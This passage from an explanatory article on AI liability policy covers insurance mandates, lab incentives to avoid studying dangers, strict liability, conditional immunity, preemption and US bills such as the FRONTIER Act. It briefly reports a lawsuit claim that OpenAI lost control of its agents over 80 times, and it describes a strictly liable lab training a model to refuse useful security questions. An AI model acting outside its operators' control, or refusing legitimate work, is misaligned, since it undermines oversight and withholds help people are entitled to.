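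Trout finds that insurers can improve safety more for catastrophes that strike outsiders than for small risks or accidents involving a firm's own products, where the firm already fears losing customers. He argues that AI labs might spend too little on preventing such catastrophes because they are racing for market share, their safety research also benefits competitors, and young companies backed by venture capital tend to be overconfident. A disaster at one lab would also damage the reputation of the others, and the careless lab would not bear that harm.

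He does not expect the insurance market to solve this alone. He proposes a legal requirement to insure, limited to catastrophic risks at a few major developers, and a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. The requirement would rule out pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they cover, because the risk would stay with the lab. In a mutual, each lab would help pay for a disaster at another, so it would have a reason to demand strict inspections of its rivals. But the arrangement could also let established labs write rules that keep new competitors out.

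Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and could benefit from a requirement to buy it, though he says the company did not fund the research.

A bigger problem is that an AI catastrophe could cost more than the whole insurance industry could pay, as Anthropic has told investors. If an insurer could offer the $100 billion lab only $20 billion of cover, the two companies together would face an expected loss of $1.2 billion, still far below the $5 billion cost to society. An insurance requirement of that size would have to improve safety mainly through the insurer's inspections and conditions rather than the premium.

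Trout notes that insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks of this kind. Some insurers are also moving to exclude more ordinary AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for some of its policies. Other companies sell specialist AI cover. In 2025, for example, Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays for certain losses when an AI system performs worse than expected.

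These changes mostly affect businesses that use AI rather than the labs. A small company that sells a medical product built on a lab's model is less likely to be able to pay damages if it cannot get insurance, which gives an injured patient more reason to sue the model provider. If specialist insurers charged less to cover products built on models with lower error rates, downstream firms would have a reason to prefer safer models even when their own customers could not tell the difference.

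### Reasons not to look for danger

All these methods depend on knowing what a model might do, and the labs are in the best position to find out. Ramakrishnan argues that the fear of lawsuits discourages them from looking. A company that studies a danger creates evidence that its product can cause the harm, which helps victims prove causation, and evidence that it knew about the risk, which can lead to punitive damages.

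Suppose a lab could spend $2 million to study whether its chatbot worsens psychosis, and there is a 30 per cent chance that it does. If the study confirmed the problem, the lab could fix it and avoid $10 million in future claims. If only future claims were at stake, the study would save the lab $1 million more than it costs, on average. But if confirming the problem also added $50 million to what the lab owes for past injuries, the study would leave it $14 million worse off on average.

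Other industries have a similar problem, but their regulators often require them to test products and report dangers. Ramakrishnan thinks the gap matters more for AI because so much of the expertise is in the labs and some of the worst risks are still poorly understood. His evidence comes mainly from toxic substances and other dangerous products, so it doesn't measure how AI labs behave. But California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows why a lab might worry. The state's claim that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times relies on OpenAI's own admission.

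Fear of creating evidence could also influence how labs release models. If criminals use an API to carry out a cyberattack, the provider's records may help prove that its model was used. With open weights, the victim may never find out which model the criminals used. Releasing open weights can therefore be legally safer for the lab, even though it is more dangerous. This applies under both strict liability and negligence, but under negligence a jury could also find that publishing the weights was careless.

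Lawsuits can also bring information out. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI allege that it squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into one week, and Ramakrishnan cites research showing that private lawsuits have helped start car recalls. Careful testing can also help a lab defend itself, as it did for OpenAI in *Walters*. The net effect on what the public learns is therefore uncertain, but a lab has the most reason to avoid a study when many people may already have been hurt.

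Extra damages could make it cheaper for a lab to study a possible harm than to remain ignorant of it. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could order them when a lab injures someone after failing to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. In the example, a 30 per cent chance of paying an extra $60 million would cost the lab $18 million on average, so the study would be the cheaper choice. He also considers extra damages for labs that did not hire independent evaluators, and personal liability for their directors after a catastrophe. He further suggests penalising a lab that left out a precaution used by a comparable developer, if that precaution would plausibly have prevented the disaster.

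A duty to test is more direct. The government can fine a lab that skips a required test even if nobody has been hurt, so the fine does not depend on the lab surviving a disaster. Laws in California and New York already require large developers to publish their protocols for catastrophic risks, but that is a weaker duty than proving to an outside expert that the protocols work.

Lawmakers could also protect what a lab discloses from being used in lawsuits. A 2005 federal law lets hospitals share analyses of their mistakes with patient safety organisations without having to give them to plaintiffs, while patients can still get their medical records. A similar law for AI could protect a lab's report on why its agent failed but leave the agent's activity logs available to victims. This would reduce the legal risk of investigating failures. It would also hide some evidence of carelessness, and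 labs would have an incentive to put as much as possible into the protected report.

Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability would be enough. In 2024 he argued in a newspaper article that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. He now thinks independent experts or officials need legal power to check labs' work before harm occurs, because highly dangerous capabilities are emerging.

### Four possible rules

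The main legal options would affect both how much labs spend on safety and what they build. These predictions are based on the models and on other industries.

| Rule | Safety spending | What labs build |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tort law | More on physical injuries that victims can prove, too little on disasters the lab could not pay for | More coding tools, fewer products that give risky advice to consumers |
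| Strict liability for dangerous capabilities | More on those capabilities, but only up to what the lab can lose | Fewer of those capabilities, including some that would help defenders |
| Conditional immunity | More on whatever the law requires, possibly less on other risks | More products in the protected fields |
| Federal preemption | Depends on the federal duties that replace state law | Little change if injury claims survive, more risky products if they do not |

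The Future of Life Institute supports strict liability when the most powerful AI systems cause catastrophic harm. Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only the labs can access the evidence, and that labs use contracts to shift liability to smaller firms. The group's model law for states, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would classify the most advanced models as products and let a victim collect the full damages from any liable company in the supply chain.

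A rule aimed at dangerous capabilities needs a definition of "dangerous". Ramakrishnan points out that a model able to attack power stations by itself has much in common with one that finds flaws in complicated code, and that defenders need to find those flaws too. Suppose a lab charges $1 for each answer about a software flaw. Out of 1,000 answers, 999 are each worth $50 to a defender, and one leads to an attack that does $10,000 in damage. Society gains nearly $40,000, but a strictly liable lab loses $9,000, so it trains its model to refuse.

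Weil would use subsidies to reward benefits like these. But as Ramakrishnan notes, a general grant would not help, because the lab would keep it and still refuse the questions. The subsidy would have to reward the useful answers themselves, which would be very hard to administer.

Limiting strict liability to catastrophes, as the Future of Life Institute proposes, would avoid this problem for small attacks. But labs would then be strictly liable only for the disasters they are least able to pay for. The rule would still make victims' cases easier to prove, and it could discourage a lab from building a capability whose profits are small compared with the value of the company. Making the lab consider the whole harm would require insurance or some other charge before the disaster.

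The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give AI developers conditional immunity from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products with clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical details of the model and the instructions that govern its behaviour, and keep both up to date. A developer that acted recklessly would lose the immunity.

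In De Chiara and colleagues' model, making the professional liable works well if the AI's accuracy is public. A liability shield that required labs to publish error rates for each medical task could therefore increase spending on accuracy. Requiring only general technical documents would increase it much less, because a doctor could not learn from them how often the model gets a child's dose wrong. Under either requirement, a lab would have a reason to sell its AI medical adviser to doctors instead of patients.

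Preemption could protect labs without requiring anything of them, or it could replace state rules with stricter federal ones. The *Riegel* ruling shielded only makers of medical devices that had passed a federal safety review. General AI models go through no such review, so blocking injury claims without adding federal safety rules would leave labs with less reason to spend on safety.

### The bills in Congress

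Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). The proposals most relevant to liability differ widely.

| Proposal | Main effect on liability | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Conditional immunity when professionals use AI | Introduced in the Senate in June 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act | Federal product liability for AI systems | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 |
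| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Federal duty of care and private lawsuits, with preemption of state law | Draft |
| Great American AI Act | Three-year preemption of state laws on AI development | Draft released in June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal safety checks, with preemption of similar state laws | Pending in a House committee since July 2026 |
| Senate talks on catastrophic risk | Federal duty of care, with preemption | No published text, and talks had stalled by late September 2026 |

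Under the AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, a company that uses a developer's AI may have to pay in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The company could then try to recover the money from the developer. The Act would also ban contract terms that make such companies waive their rights. A business that ran a foreign lab's open-weight model could thus end up responsible for the lab's mistakes as well as its own, which would make an API from a wealthy American provider more attractive.

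Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act combines preemption with more liability. By allowing private lawsuits and state enforcement and narrowing Section 230 protection, the bill is likely to increase litigation, according to National Law Review. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, which appears to cover the same bill, describes a duty on developers to reduce foreseeable harm and liability shared between developers and the companies that use their systems. A House Democrat has released a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

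President Trump called for a single federal standard in November 2025 and signed an executive order on the subject a month later. Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) argues that overriding state laws will still take a compromise between the parties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, attempted such a compromise in June 2026 with their draft Great American AI Act, which would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft also covered other subjects, including AI literacy and international standards (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

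In July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It would give large developers several duties that a lawsuit cannot impose in advance:

- They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and pay for an independent audit every year.
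- They must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model.
- The very largest must also hire a licensed outside verifier, which would have access to unredacted records and report at least every six months.

A developer that ignored these duties could pay up to $1 million per violation per day. A year-long violation could therefore cost $365 million. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* compares the same daily penalty in the June draft with state laws that cap the total at $1 million to $3 million. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

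The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, so it would direct spending towards the dangers that tort law handles worst. If a chatbot gave one patient a fatal drug schedule, the death would fall outside this definition, but the patient's family could still sue. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill blocks new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting but preserves generally applicable laws, so ordinary negligence claims should survive.

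The FRONTIER Act would do less to reassure a lab that fears creating evidence. It would exempt the verifiers' reports from freedom-of-information requests, but the lab would have to publish a redacted version and keep the full one for five years. The exemption would not stop a court from ordering the lab to show the full report to a plaintiff. But the lab could not avoid that risk by refusing to investigate, because the law would require the assessment.

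The *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would give its broadest legal protection to verifiers. A licensed verifier could not be sued over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct. This would encourage specialists to enter a business where one missed danger could otherwise ruin them. But labs choose and pay their verifiers, so a lenient verifier might win more work, and victims could not sue it for carelessness. The government would have to rely mainly on its power to withhold licences to keep verifiers careful.

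*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a duty to design advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block a release, and the lab could challenge the decision in court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) describes one option under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. Labs would then have to demonstrate reasonable care before an accident instead of defending their conduct afterwards.

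The plan would also override state AI laws, but there is no text to show whether that would include the right to sue. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported doubts that the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election.
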